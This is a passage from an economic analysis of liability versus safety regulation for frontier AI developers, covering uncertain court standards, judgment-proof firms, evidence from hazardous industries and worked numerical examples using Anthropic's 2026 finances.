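Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment also titled *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a mistake in the formula A(x)R(x). In the original model, the court's standard is uncertain because the danger is uncertain. The court learns at trial how bad the danger was and asks for the care that would have been right for it. The formula uses the overall average harm, but the average is higher in the cases a company loses because courts are strictest when the harm is greatest.

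For example, suppose an accident has a 1% chance of happening and is equally likely to cause $1 billion or $9 billion of harm. A court would find the company careful enough if the harm were $1 billion, but not if it were $9 billion. The formula multiplies 1% by the average harm of $5 billion and by the one-half chance of losing, which gives an expected payment of $25 million. But the company loses only when the harm is $9 billion, so it should expect to pay $45 million.

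Ewerhart and Schmitz repair the proof by adding two premises. Damages must equal the harm expected in advance, here $5 billion whichever case occurs, and the probability of an accident must not depend on whatever makes the court strict or lenient. They call both premises mild, but the first departs from tort law, where compensatory damages normally follow the actual loss. If courts award the actual loss, a company has more reason to take care than the formula implies, and the danger of too little care is somewhat smaller.

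Still, the main result does not depend on the extra premise about damages. Courts may also be unpredictable for reasons unrelated to the size of the harm, such as how demanding a particular judge is or which expert witness the jury believes. Calfee and Craswell model the uncertain standard this way and find the same two opposing effects.

### Victims who can protect themselves

The discussion so far has assumed that only the company can prevent the accident, but potential victims often can too. This creates a separate problem when damages cannot fully compensate them. *Inadequate Compensation and Multiple Equilibria* (D'Antoni and Tabbach, 2013) gives an example based loosely on an 1882 lawsuit over a railway worker's death. Preventing a fatal accident would cost the injurer 20 or the victim 40. If neither prevents it, the victim dies and the injurer pays the heirs 100.

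The injurer should take the precaution, because it costs the injurer 20 and the victim 40. Liability of 100 does not guarantee this, even though it is far more than 20. A victim who would die in the accident could not use the money, and so has every reason to spend the 40 to prevent it. An injurer who expects this can save the 20 and will never have to pay damages, since no accident will happen. The outcome in which the injurer takes care and the victim relies on that is equally stable. Each may also wrongly count on the other, and then the accident happens.

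If money could make good the loss, compensation of slightly more than 60 would solve the problem. The victim's uncompensated loss would fall below 40, so self-protection would no longer be worthwhile and the injurer could not count on it. When compensation is impossible, a regulation can require the injurer to spend the 20 regardless of what the victim does.

D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019), in *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation*, apply this kind of reasoning to negligence. They find that regulation lets courts use a higher and more efficient negligence standard, and that the regulatory minimum should be lower than that standard. The earlier example suggests why. A company that faces a demanding court standard may prefer to ignore it and let frightened victims protect themselves. A regulatory minimum makes ignoring the standard less attractive, so courts can set it higher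 without driving companies to stop complying. Unlike the result of Kolstad and colleagues, this one does not depend on uncertainty about the law.

Some AI harms fit this pattern. A hospital can protect its computers against worms written with the help of an AI system, and the system's developer might rely on hospitals to do so, even where it would be far cheaper for the developer to block the misuse. Patients who die because a hospital's computers failed cannot be compensated. The argument has less force for harms like an engineered pandemic, because ordinary people can do little to protect themselves and the developer cannot expect them to.

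### Which case frontier AI resembles

Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering, then a new technology, as their example of wide uncertainty, and car accidents as their example of narrow uncertainty. They suggest this difference could explain why governments usually regulate new hazards in advance and leave familiar ones to lawsuits. Frontier AI looks much more like genetic engineering in the 1980s than like car accidents.

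In the numerical example, developers start to take too little care roughly when a fairly strict court and a fairly lenient one, each one standard deviation from the middle, would tolerate accident probabilities that differ by a factor of five. The developer introduced at the start could halve the probability of a $5 billion accident with every $20 million it spent. If it can spend any amount, its first-best care is about $56 million, and it takes too little care once the standard deviation exceeds about $23 million. At that point the lenient court would accept a 1.3% chance of the accident and the strict one only 0.26%. Specialists disagree about the risks of frontier systems by much more than a factor of five, and it is hard to see why judges and juries would agree more closely.

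Lawsuits could narrow the range of what a court might call careful. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week of October 2026. The states coordinated, and their complaints share long identical passages, but each state filed separately, so courts could reach different answers. Many of the claims also echo earlier ones against the social media company Meta, and rulings on those would give little guidance on how thoroughly a laboratory should test a system before release. Other cases end without a ruling. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that the chatbot company Character.AI settled. In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026), a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, expects jurisdictions to diverge further because the United States has no single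 federal standard.

Even a clear verdict may come too late to guide other companies. Fathom, an advocacy group, imagines a juror deciding whether an AI company chose reasonable tests and safeguards ten years earlier, in a field that has changed completely since. Other companies would learn almost nothing from the verdict about what reasonable care requires of them now. This argument is probably right about particular techniques, but it is less convincing about general duties, such as investigating a warning sign before release, which should still apply after several generations of technology.

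Written industry standards reduce this uncertainty less than one might expect. In a survey of reported decisions, *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) found that courts consistently refuse to treat such standards as settling whether a company was careful. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes that a developer file a record stating how long its safety evaluation remains valid, how it will monitor the system, and what it will fall back on if the monitoring raises an alarm. Running the system past the expiry date without a new evaluation, or past an alarm without withdrawing it, would automatically count as negligence. This would remove uncertainty about the least a court will demand, but a developer that honoured its record could still lose in court unless the law treated compliance as sufficient care.

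Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that large corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favourable rules as long as they are clear. In the example's wide case, the company expects to spend $4.32 million on care and $0.74 million on damages, so it would accept any known standard up to $5.06 million, which is more than first-best care. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, add that unpredictable courts discourage companies from starting useful activities, which matters when the benefits to society exceed the profits. But with frontier AI, some of the releases that uncertainty discourages may be too risky anyway. Uncertainty also makes the company bear part of its residual risk, because it expects to pay some damages, while a company that meets a known negligence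 standard would bear none.

How well a frontier AI developer can predict a court's judgment depends on the precaution. A developer can be fairly sure that a court would find it careless for skipping a dangerous-capability test that all its competitors run. The narrow case applies to such precautions, and the likely excess is some duplicated testing and a lot of paperwork. The wide case applies to more expensive decisions, such as whether to delay a release for three months because of one ambiguous result. No court has said what is reasonable there, and a plaintiff may never learn that the question came up. Developers may therefore expect courts to be lenient as well as unpredictable about such decisions, which was the far more costly problem in the example.

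A regulator that cannot tell whether courts are predictable should start with a modest minimum. In the example, a minimum of $3.56 million brings about first-best care if courts are unpredictable. If courts are predictable, the company spends only about $1,700 more on care than it would without the minimum, because hardly any court would have accepted less. Reduced harm offsets most of that, so the total cost rises by only about $300. A minimum set at the first-best level is riskier when liability stays in place, since it pushes care too high in both cases. This advice assumes that the company can pay whatever the court awards. Kolstad and colleagues left bankruptcy out of their model, and a company that could pay only a small part of the damages would gain much less from avoiding a finding of negligence.

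## Companies that cannot pay for the harm they risk

A company that could not pay in full for the harm it risks has weak incentives to prevent that harm. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. J. S. Summers compared strict liability with negligence for such companies in *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983). In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell added insurance and the decision whether to engage in the dangerous activity at all. He found that such a company takes too little care, does too much of the activity, and has little reason to insure.

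Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may spend too little on the plant's safety. It may also build the plant when a coal-fired one would be better for everyone, because it weighs the savings in production costs against only a small part of the possible losses.

### An illustrative developer

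A worked example shows how large these effects can be when the harm is far beyond what a company owns. The AI developer in it is invented, and so are all its numbers. Each year it runs a risk of causing a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of harm. If it spends x billion dollars a year on care, the annual risk is

p(x) = 0.01 × e^(−x).

The risk is 1% if the company spends nothing on care, and each further $0.69 billion spent on care halves it. If the company spends x billion dollars, the expected harm is 100e^(−x) billion dollars. This is the same formula as in the example of unpredictable courts, but with billions in place of millions.

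First-best care therefore costs $4.6 billion a year (ln 100, in billions). It leaves a risk of 1 in 10,000 and an expected harm of $1 billion, for a total cost of $5.6 billion.

Suppose the developer is strictly liable and expects to pay $250 billion if the catastrophe happens. It then minimises x + 2.5e^(−x), so it spends ln 2.5, or $0.92 billion, on care. This is a fifth of what it should spend, and it leaves a risk of 1 in 250, which is forty times what it should be. The expected harm is $40 billion a year, of which the developer expects to pay $1 billion.

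With this formula, the remaining risk under strict liability is one divided by the expected payout in billions, so halving the payout doubles the risk. If the expected payout is $100 billion or less, the developer spends nothing on care, because even the first dollar spent would save it no more than a dollar. In Shavell's general model, too, injurers with few enough assets take no care.

The effect on activity is just as large. With an expected payout of $250 billion, care and expected damages cost the developer $1.92 billion a year, so it stays in business if its profit before those costs exceeds that. At the level of care it takes, its activity costs society $40.9 billion a year. If it earned $5 billion a year before those costs and nobody else benefited, it would keep operating and make society about $36 billion a year worse off. A regulation requiring first-best care would remove most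 of this error, because the developer would then bear $4.63 billion of the $5.61 billion annual cost to society. It could still operate when it shouldn't, but only if the activity was worth nearly as much as it cost society.

The developer would not buy liability insurance voluntarily, because it would then have to pay for the whole expected harm. If an insurer could observe the developer's care and charged a fair price, the cheapest full coverage would cost the developer $5.6 billion, of which $4.6 billion would go to care and $1 billion to the premium. Without insurance it pays $1.92 billion. Only $25 million of the premium would protect the developer's own money, and the rest would cover losses it could otherwise leave to the victims. Shavell shows that a risk-neutral company that cannot pay for the harm never buys insurance voluntarily, and that a risk-averse one buys it only if its assets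 are above a critical level. Governments sometimes make coverage compulsory. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) explains that this tends to improve care only when insurers can observe it.

### Negligence with an accurate court

Negligence can give a judgment-proof company (one that cannot pay full damages) a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does, because under negligence a company that takes proper care owes nothing.

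If the court requires first-best care, the illustrative developer can comply for $4.6 billion and owe nothing. If it does not comply, it will take the care it would take under strict liability, which costs it 1 + ln(L/100) billion dollars, where L is the expected payout in billions. Complying is cheaper when L exceeds about $3.7 trillion, which is 37% of the $10 trillion harm, as in Shavell's 1984 example. Strict liability produces first-best care only when the expected payout reaches the full $10 trillion.

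| Expected payout | Care under strict liability | Remaining annual risk | Care under negligence | Remaining annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | None | 1 in 100 | None | 1 in 100 |
| $250 billion | $0.92 billion | 1 in 250 | $0.92 billion | 1 in 250 |
| $1 trillion | $2.3 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $2.3 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| $3.7 trillion | $3.6 billion | 1 in 3,700 | $4.6 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
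| $10 trillion | $4.6 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $4.6 billion | 1 in 10,000 |

Shavell proves a general version of this result. Under negligence, injurers start to take efficient care once their assets reach a threshold that is lower than the harm they could cause. Negligence has an advantage over strict liability only above that threshold. A developer with an expected payout of $250 billion is below it, so the developer ignores the court's standard and behaves as it would under strict liability.

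The result also requires an accurate and predictable court. If the court demanded $5 billion instead, the developer would comply only if its expected payout were at least $5.5 trillion. If the court demanded the right amount but still blamed a compliant developer half the time, the threshold would be about $4.6 trillion.

How courts treat causation matters even more. In *Disappearing Defendants V. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue that negligence is better than strict liability only under certain conditions, which do not always hold once courts take causation into account. In the illustrative case, negligence loses its advantage completely if the developer pays only for catastrophes that first-best care would have prevented. The developer then meets the standard only when its expected payout is $10 trillion, and below that it takes the same care as under strict liability.

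A court could reduce the risk more by setting the standard of care too low than by setting it correctly. With an expected payout of $250 billion, the developer would obey any standard up to $1.92 billion. A standard of $1.9 billion would reduce the risk from 1 in 250 to about 1 in 670 and the expected harm from $40 billion to $15 billion. The correct standard of $4.6 billion would achieve nothing, because the developer would rather ignore it. To use this effect, though, a court would have to base the standard on how much the company could pay instead of how much care the danger justified, so companies with less money would face a lower standard.

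Economists also disagree about the ranking when care costs money. In Shavell's model, care takes effort, which leaves the company's assets untouched. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care is a cash expense, strict liability can produce more care than negligence. The cash would be lost anyway if an accident bankrupted the company, so a dollar spent on care costs it a little less than a dollar. T. R. Beard had used the same reasoning in 1990 to show that a company unable to pay might even take too much care. In *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (1997), van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon reply that such a company would put its spare cash out of victims' reach by paying it to shareholders as dividends, so every dollar of care would cost the shareholders a full dollar. The dispute hardly matters for the illustrative developer, because the discount equals the chance of the catastrophe,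 so a dollar of care costs at least 99 cents either way.

### When some companies can pay and others cannot

Schmitz also objects to Shavell's 1984 model of using regulation and liability together, in which all companies have the same assets and some escape being sued. A court could make up for the missing lawsuits by multiplying damages, as long as companies can pay the higher amount.

Schmitz proves that once courts do this, combining regulation and liability is never better than using the better of the two alone, provided all companies are equally wealthy. Liability then leads every company whose potential harm is within its expected payout to take the socially optimal level of care. Adding a low standard makes some of these companies spend too much and helps nobody. A standard high enough to affect the companies that cannot pay requires more care than liability would make them take, so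 liability has no effect.

The result changes if companies differ in wealth. Suppose that in Shavell's 1984 example, where harms range from $10,000 to $100,000, every victim sues. Half of the companies at each level of harm have $100,000, enough to pay for any accident, and the other half have $20,000. Liability works perfectly for the companies with $100,000 but badly for those with $20,000. The following figures show the average total cost of care and harm per company.

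| Policy | Average total cost |
|---|---|
| Liability alone | $99.03 |
| A standard of $86.12 for everyone, no liability | $96.13 |
| A standard of about $84.60 for everyone, plus liability | $95.84 |
| A standard of $86.12 for poor companies, liability alone for rich ones | $95.37 |

Combining regulation and liability works better here than using either alone, even when courts make no mistakes. The safety standard constrains poor companies, while liability leads the more dangerous rich companies to exceed it. As in Shavell's model, the best standard is lower with liability than without it, because a high standard forces rich companies that could do little harm to overspend on safety.

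As the last row shows, Schmitz's argument for joint use doesn't apply if the regulator can set a different standard for each level of wealth, because then no company needs both tools. However, Schmitz notes that people may find it unacceptable to exempt rich companies from a rule that binds poor ones, and that the exemption might violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

A large frontier AI developer may be able to pay for a $5 billion accident that would bankrupt a start-up, but neither could pay for $10 trillion of harm. Differences in wealth are therefore a much stronger reason to combine regulation and liability for medium-sized accidents than for catastrophes, where regulation has to control how much care every developer takes.

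### Gambling when near ruin

A company also chooses which kinds of risk to run, and limited assets distort that choice. Suppose a developer with $250 billion to lose can build a system in two ways. The first carries a 1% chance of a $250 billion accident, and the second a 0.5% chance of a $10 trillion accident. The expected harm is $2.5 billion from the first design and $50 billion from the second. Because the developer can pay at most $250 billion, it expects to pay $2.5 billion with the first design and only $1.25 billion with the second. It therefore prefers the second design, even though the expected harm is twenty times greater.

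Debt gives shareholders another reason to take risks. Suppose that a developer has $50 billion in assets and owes $45 billion, so its shareholders would keep $5 billion if it closed today. A hurried release might raise the assets to $70 billion or reduce them to $10 billion, with equal probability. On average, the release would reduce the assets by $10 billion. But shareholders would get $25 billion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, an average of $12.5 billion, so they gain from the gamble. The lenders bear the loss, and so do any third parties the release harms.

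Even a company without debts may behave like this if it expects to lose its business anyway. If the illustrative developer thought a rival had a 60% chance of putting it out of business within the year, it would value the $250 billion it could lose in a catastrophe at only $100 billion, and would spend nothing on care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes frontier developers as being in an existential race for market share, in which the urge to survive can distort spending on safety.

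The evidence that companies in trouble take bigger gambles is mixed. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) cites at least three studies that are consistent with this idea and three that are not. To keep their jobs, managers may avoid gambles that shareholders would like, but the form of their pay could change that. In the paper's own study of pollution, companies whose executives' pay rose with the volatility of the share price, as it does with stock options, responded most to weaker liability.

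### Evidence from hazardous industries

If a company can't be made to pay more than it owns, a rich company can escape liability by having a poor one do the dangerous work. In 1973, Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two of its former employees owned and ran. The plant contaminated its own air and discharged Kepone into the James River. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) reports that the company never paid the fine because it was worth $32 by then.

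Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) tested whether this was a general pattern. They studied hazards such as workplace carcinogens, where damages are large and disease appears many years after exposure, so a small company has plenty of time to close before anyone sues. Using regressions on the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability for such diseases expanded, they linked changes in liability rules to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors. They concluded that companies may well have been spinning off hazardous work to protect their assets.

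But more small firms could appear for another reason. Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, models an industry in which every firm can pay in full. If stricter liability raises the cost of an extra unit of output by more than it raises the average cost, each firm produces less, and new firms enter to meet part of the remaining demand. Safety in this model is still at the first-best level. An increase in the number of small firms is therefore consistent with the judgment-proof problem but does not prove it.

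Evidence on the accidents themselves is more useful. Alberini and Austin studied toxic spills reported to the EPA from 1987 to 1995, while the number of states imposing strict liability for cleaning up hazardous sites rose from 27 to 40. Their earlier work found that states with strict liability had more spills, even after adopting it. The 1999 study accounted for the greater likelihood that states with serious spills would pass these laws, and found that strict liability reduced the severity of spills. Its results also suggest that riskier processes moved to smaller firms, which the law affected less. According to another version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, small firms may have specialised in the riskier work without necessarily becoming more numerous, a change that entry figures like those of Ringleb and Wiggins could miss.

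Some companies in oil shipping have done this openly. In 1990, when Congress was about to remove the dollar limits on liability for oil spills, some shippers prepared to divide their fleets into companies that each owned a single ship. Van ’t Veld and colleagues report that such companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Much of that increase may have come before the law, since it passed only in 1990. Van ’t Veld and colleagues also describe a Texas oil trader who offered to hold refiners' oil at sea, and bear the liability for it, for at least 10 cents a barrel.

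Akey and Appel have the strongest research design, because they can compare plants whose parent companies became less exposed to liability with plants whose parents did not. The federal Superfund law makes polluters pay for cleaning up toxic sites. Before 1998, courts in some parts of the United States made a parent company pay if it controlled, or could have controlled, a bankrupt subsidiary. Courts elsewhere almost never did. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court set a narrow rule nationwide, so parents' liability risk fell only in the first group of regions, which held about half of the plants in the data.

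Akey and Appel followed the plants of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, comparing plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, plants in the affected regions increased their toxic releases into the ground by 5% to 9% relative to the others. For plants with publicly traded parents, the increase was about 17%. Pollution-reducing improvements to production processes fell by 15% to 17%. Output and employment did not measurably change, so in the model's terms the plants took less care but kept their activity level about the same.

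The details fit the judgment-proof explanation. The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, where a parent's protection from liability matters most. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, which makes it less likely that another change in those regions caused it. The companies report their own emissions, but they have a reason to report accurately because they can be penalized for false reports and not for high emissions.

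Throughout this period, a separate federal law also regulated how these plants handled and disposed of hazardous waste in both groups of regions. Pollution still rose where liability became weaker. This is direct evidence that liability can make companies take precautions they would not take under regulation alone, although the effect here was moderate.

In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied a change in the opposite direction, a 2001 Texas law that required oil and gas producers to buy private insurance for damages beyond their own assets. Producers can leave behind polluted land and unplugged wells, and a small producer can go bankrupt instead of cleaning up. Insurers set premiums based on a producer's ability to cover environmental costs and its safety record, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research.

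Boomhower used the state's administrative records to compare how small and large producers responded. Small producers' environmental results improved substantially, and their production fell. Most of the production they lost moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower suggests that it may have been doing more harm than good. This matches both of Shavell's predictions about behaviour, because the small firms had been taking too little care and some had been drilling wells that were not worth the risk.

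Oil and gas wells are still transferred to companies that can't pay to plug them. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) compiles records of hundreds of thousands of well transfers between 1992 and 2023. Low-value wells were especially likely to go to low-value firms, and after a transfer they produced about as much as similar wells but were less likely to be plugged.

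### How far AI developers resemble small drillers

The judgment-proof problem depends on a company's size relative to the harm it could cause, so a frontier developer can have the same problem as a much smaller Texas driller. A driller with $50,000 that faces a $2 million cleanup can pay for one-fortieth of the damage, as can the illustrative developer with $250 billion that faces a $10 trillion catastrophe. Both can keep the profits if things go well and leave most of the loss to others if they don't.

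The comparison works less well for smaller accidents. A driller with a nearly exhausted well may have little to lose from any serious spill. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars would pay in full for a $1 billion accident and would also lose customers, so liability gives it a strong reason to prevent one. For accidents of that size, small companies that build risky products on a large developer's system are more like the drillers. A large developer could leave its most dangerous applications to such companies, much as Allied Chemical did with Kepone.

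Texas insurers could also learn from experience. The state had many wells and many accidents, so a producer's record was some evidence of its risk. But an AI developer may have a perfect record until a catastrophe happens, and an insurer that based its premiums on that record would charge almost nothing.

The Texas law worked partly because there were safer companies with enough money to take over the small producers' business. In AI, moving the work from start-ups to the largest developers would help with accidents those developers could pay for, but not with a $10 trillion catastrophe, which even the largest developer could not pay for.

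## What liability adds above an approved risk level

The illustrative developer could cause a $10 trillion catastrophe. If it expected to pay $250 billion for one, it would spend $0.92 billion a year on care, leaving an annual risk of 1 in 250. Suppose a government now approves a risk of 1 in 1,000, which requires the developer to spend $2.3 billion a year. Keeping it liable as well doesn't change its spending, because liability alone would lead it to spend much less than that. If its expected payout were large enough, though, it would spend more than the approval requires.

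### The threshold

Let r be the approved risk, L the expected payout in billions of dollars, and k the proportional fall in risk per extra billion dollars spent on care. For the illustrative developer, k is 1, so spending another $10 million on care lowers its risk by about 1%.

At the approved level, each further dollar of care saves the developer krL dollars in expected damages. It spends that dollar only if the saving exceeds a dollar, so liability adds care only if

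L > 1/(kr).

Above this threshold, the developer keeps spending until its risk has fallen to 1/(kL). Below it, the developer stays at r.

For an approved risk of 1 in 1,000, the threshold is $1 trillion. For 1 in 10,000, the first-best level here, it is $10 trillion, which is the full harm. When the approved risk is lower, liability therefore requires a larger payout to reduce risk further, but there is also less excess risk left to remove.

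The last column of the next table is for a developer with $1.75 trillion to lose in court and a 70% chance of losing it, so its expected payout is $1.225 trillion.

| Approved annual risk | Threshold for liability to add care | Net gain forgone each year by stopping there | Share of that gain liability recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 250 | $250 billion | $35.3 billion | 86% |
| 1 in 500 | $500 billion | $16.0 billion | 68% |
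| 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | $6.7 billion | 24% |
| 1 in 2,000 | $2 trillion | $2.4 billion | None |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 trillion | None | Nothing to recover |

At the approved risk level of 1 in 1,000, care costs $2.3 billion a year and the expected harm is $10 billion, for a total of $12.3 billion. First-best care would reduce the total to $5.6 billion, saving $6.7 billion. Liability leads the developer to reduce its risk to 1 in 1,225. The extra care costs $203 million a year and lowers the expected harm by $1.84 billion, a net gain of $1.63 billion. This achieves about a quarter of the possible saving with less than a tenth of the extra spending that would be worthwhile, because the first dollars of extra care prevent the most harm.

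A negligence rule would produce the same care, because this payout is well below the roughly $3.7 trillion at which the developer would start to comply with an accurate court's standard.

This assumes the company is still worth $1.75 trillion when the victims sue. If the accident halved its value, the expected payout would be 70% of $875 billion, or $612.5 billion. That is below the threshold, so by this formula liability would add nothing.

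### Losses without a lawsuit

That last result needs a correction because Shavell's model leaves out a loss that a real company would count. If the accident halves the company's value, its shareholders have lost $875 billion before anyone sues.

With the loss included, the developer has $875 billion plus $612.5 billion at stake, or about $1.49 trillion, and it reduces its risk to about 1 in 1,490. Without liability it would have stopped at the approved level of 1 in 1,000, because neither amount alone is enough to make it reduce the risk further. Liability therefore recovers 43% of the forgone gain, more than it does when the accident leaves the company's value intact.

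| Share of value the accident destroys by itself | Risk without liability | Risk with liability | Share of the $6.7 billion that liability recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,225 | 24% |
| Half | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,490 | 43% |
| Four fifths | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 1,645 | 13% |
| All | 1 in 1,750 | 1 in 1,750 | None |

Liability adds most when the accident would hurt the company badly but leave it with substantial assets to pay damages. If the accident would destroy the company anyway, a lawsuit only determines who gets what is left. The first column should not include any fall in the share price caused by investors expecting the company to pay damages, since that would count those damages twice.

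Anthropic, the developer of the AI system Claude, described such losses to investors before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It warned that a severe incident could damage customers' trust and bring regulatory costs as well as liability, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The share of a developer's value that would disappear is a guess, and the table shows that the answer depends heavily on that guess.

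### Developers' finances in late 2026

Anthropic's market value is close to the level at which liability starts to matter. With a 70% chance of paying and no other losses, a developer reaches the $1 trillion threshold only if it is worth at least $1.43 trillion. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) puts the company below that level, while *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) puts it above, at about $1.75 trillion on the same day. The figures probably differ in whether they count shares that the company has promised but not yet issued.

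The price also moves quickly. The Chinese technology news site 快科技 reported in *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026) that the company lost about $500 billion of value in its first few days of trading. It was worth less than $1 trillion on November 25, then gained more than $500 billion in six trading days. The Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 put the value at $1.57 trillion on December 3 in *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026). By the simple formula, liability would have added nothing to an approved risk of 1 in 1,000 in late November and a little in early December, though the danger had not changed.

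A court could not collect these sums, because market value is what investors will pay for a share of future profits, and they would pay much less after a catastrophe. Cash is easier to collect. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line that lenders might well withdraw after a disaster. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received, before expenses, about $91.6 billion from its public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to companies such as Google and NVIDIA. The total is about $264 billion, close to the payout assumed for the illustrative developer. At the end of June, before the offering, only two companies other than banks held more cash, according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly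 strong*. Yet $264 billion would cover less than 3% of a $10 trillion harm.

The victims might not get all of it either. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, which is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (ABC News, 2026) reports that $70 billion of this falls due within twelve months. If the company went bankrupt, suppliers with broken contracts would compete with the victims for the same money. Insurance might not cover the shortfall. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company told investors its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity.

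The company reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It is therefore not close to ruin and has no special reason to gamble. That could change if revenue growth slowed further, which Williams thinks could leave the company struggling to meet its spending commitments.

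Liability can deter more than it compensates, because a developer's owners can lose more than its victims receive. Suppose that after an accident a developer was still worth $800 billion and had $250 billion in cash. If the damages bankrupted it, its shareholders would lose the whole $800 billion, while the victims would get the cash and whatever someone would pay for a business whose best staff were leaving. The calculations above therefore use market value, not cash, to measure what the owners could lose.

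They also assume that the company minimises its own costs. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. It may therefore take more care than a cost-minimising company. But it has also told investors that delaying a release for more testing could weaken its competitive position, and Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own. Its legal form is therefore not a good reason to count on much extra care.

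### Smaller harms and shared precautions

An approved risk level applies only to a defined harm, and a developer can do a great deal of damage outside that definition. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. If the approval covers only harms above $1 trillion, it does not cover a disaster on the scale of Katrina. A developer with $264 billion in cash could pay for that disaster, but for less than 2% of the cost of the pandemic.

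Liability works far better for these smaller harms. For the developer introduced at the start of the analysis, every $20 million spent on care would halve the probability of a $5 billion accident. Without liability, a rule covering the accident, or losses of its own to fear, the developer would spend nothing, and the expected harm would be $200 million. With a 70% chance of having to pay, it spends about $46 million, and care and expected harm total $87 million. The lowest possible total is $85 million, so liability recovers about 98% of the available gain. Frontier developers can pay sums of this size. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) mentions a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, equal to about 1% of Anthropic's cash on hand, that the company's insurance did not fully cover.

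Some precautions against ordinary accidents also make a catastrophe less likely. For example, monitoring what an AI system does on a customer's network might stop both a small theft and a worm that disables hospitals. A developer that monitors the system to avoid lawsuits over thefts would then also reduce its catastrophic risk, even if it could never pay for the damage such a worm would cause.

This effect could be large. Suppose the illustrative developer, with its expected payout of $250 billion, would also cause smaller accidents if it took no care, with harm averaging $20 billion a year. Suppose also that the same spending reduces both kinds of accident at the same rate, and that the developer has a 70% chance of paying for the smaller ones. It then spends $2.8 billion on care, and its catastrophic risk falls to 1 in 1,650. Liability for the catastrophe alone would leave the risk at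 the approved 1 in 1,000. In this example, liability lowers the risk below the approved level if the smaller accidents would average more than about $10.7 billion a year without care.

Other precautions protect only against the catastrophe. For example, a filter that refuses questions about making a virus more contagious probably prevents few ordinary lawsuits. If the same engineers could work on either problem, liability might draw them away from the filter and towards the accidents that the company would have to pay for. Enforcing the approved risk level limits this shift, because the developer cannot let its catastrophic risk rise above that level. The worked example is optimistic because it assumes that every precaution protects against both ordinary accidents and catastrophe.

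Liability also doesn't reward a developer for making its competitors' systems safer. Friedman points out that once a company releases a tool for controlling AI behaviour, other companies can copy or reverse-engineer it, so the developer has trouble profiting from it. If three equally risky companies would all use such a tool, the company that pays to develop it avoids only its own expected damages, a third of the total.

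### Differences between developers

The threshold does not depend on how dangerous a system is before any precautions. A developer that starts with a riskier system must spend more to reach a risk of 1 in 1,000, but from that point another $10 million still lowers its risk by 1%. The size of the harm also doesn't affect the threshold once it exceeds what the company can lose.

Developers differ in how much they have to lose. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion at the offering price and gives a private valuation target of $1.25 trillion for its rival OpenAI. If each company had a 70% chance of paying out its full value and no other losses, the expected payouts would be $1.05 trillion for Anthropic and $875 billion for OpenAI. Liability would lead Anthropic to reduce its risk slightly below an approved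 level of 1 in 1,000, but would leave OpenAI at that level. A start-up worth $10 billion would have an expected payout far too small for liability to reduce its risk any further.

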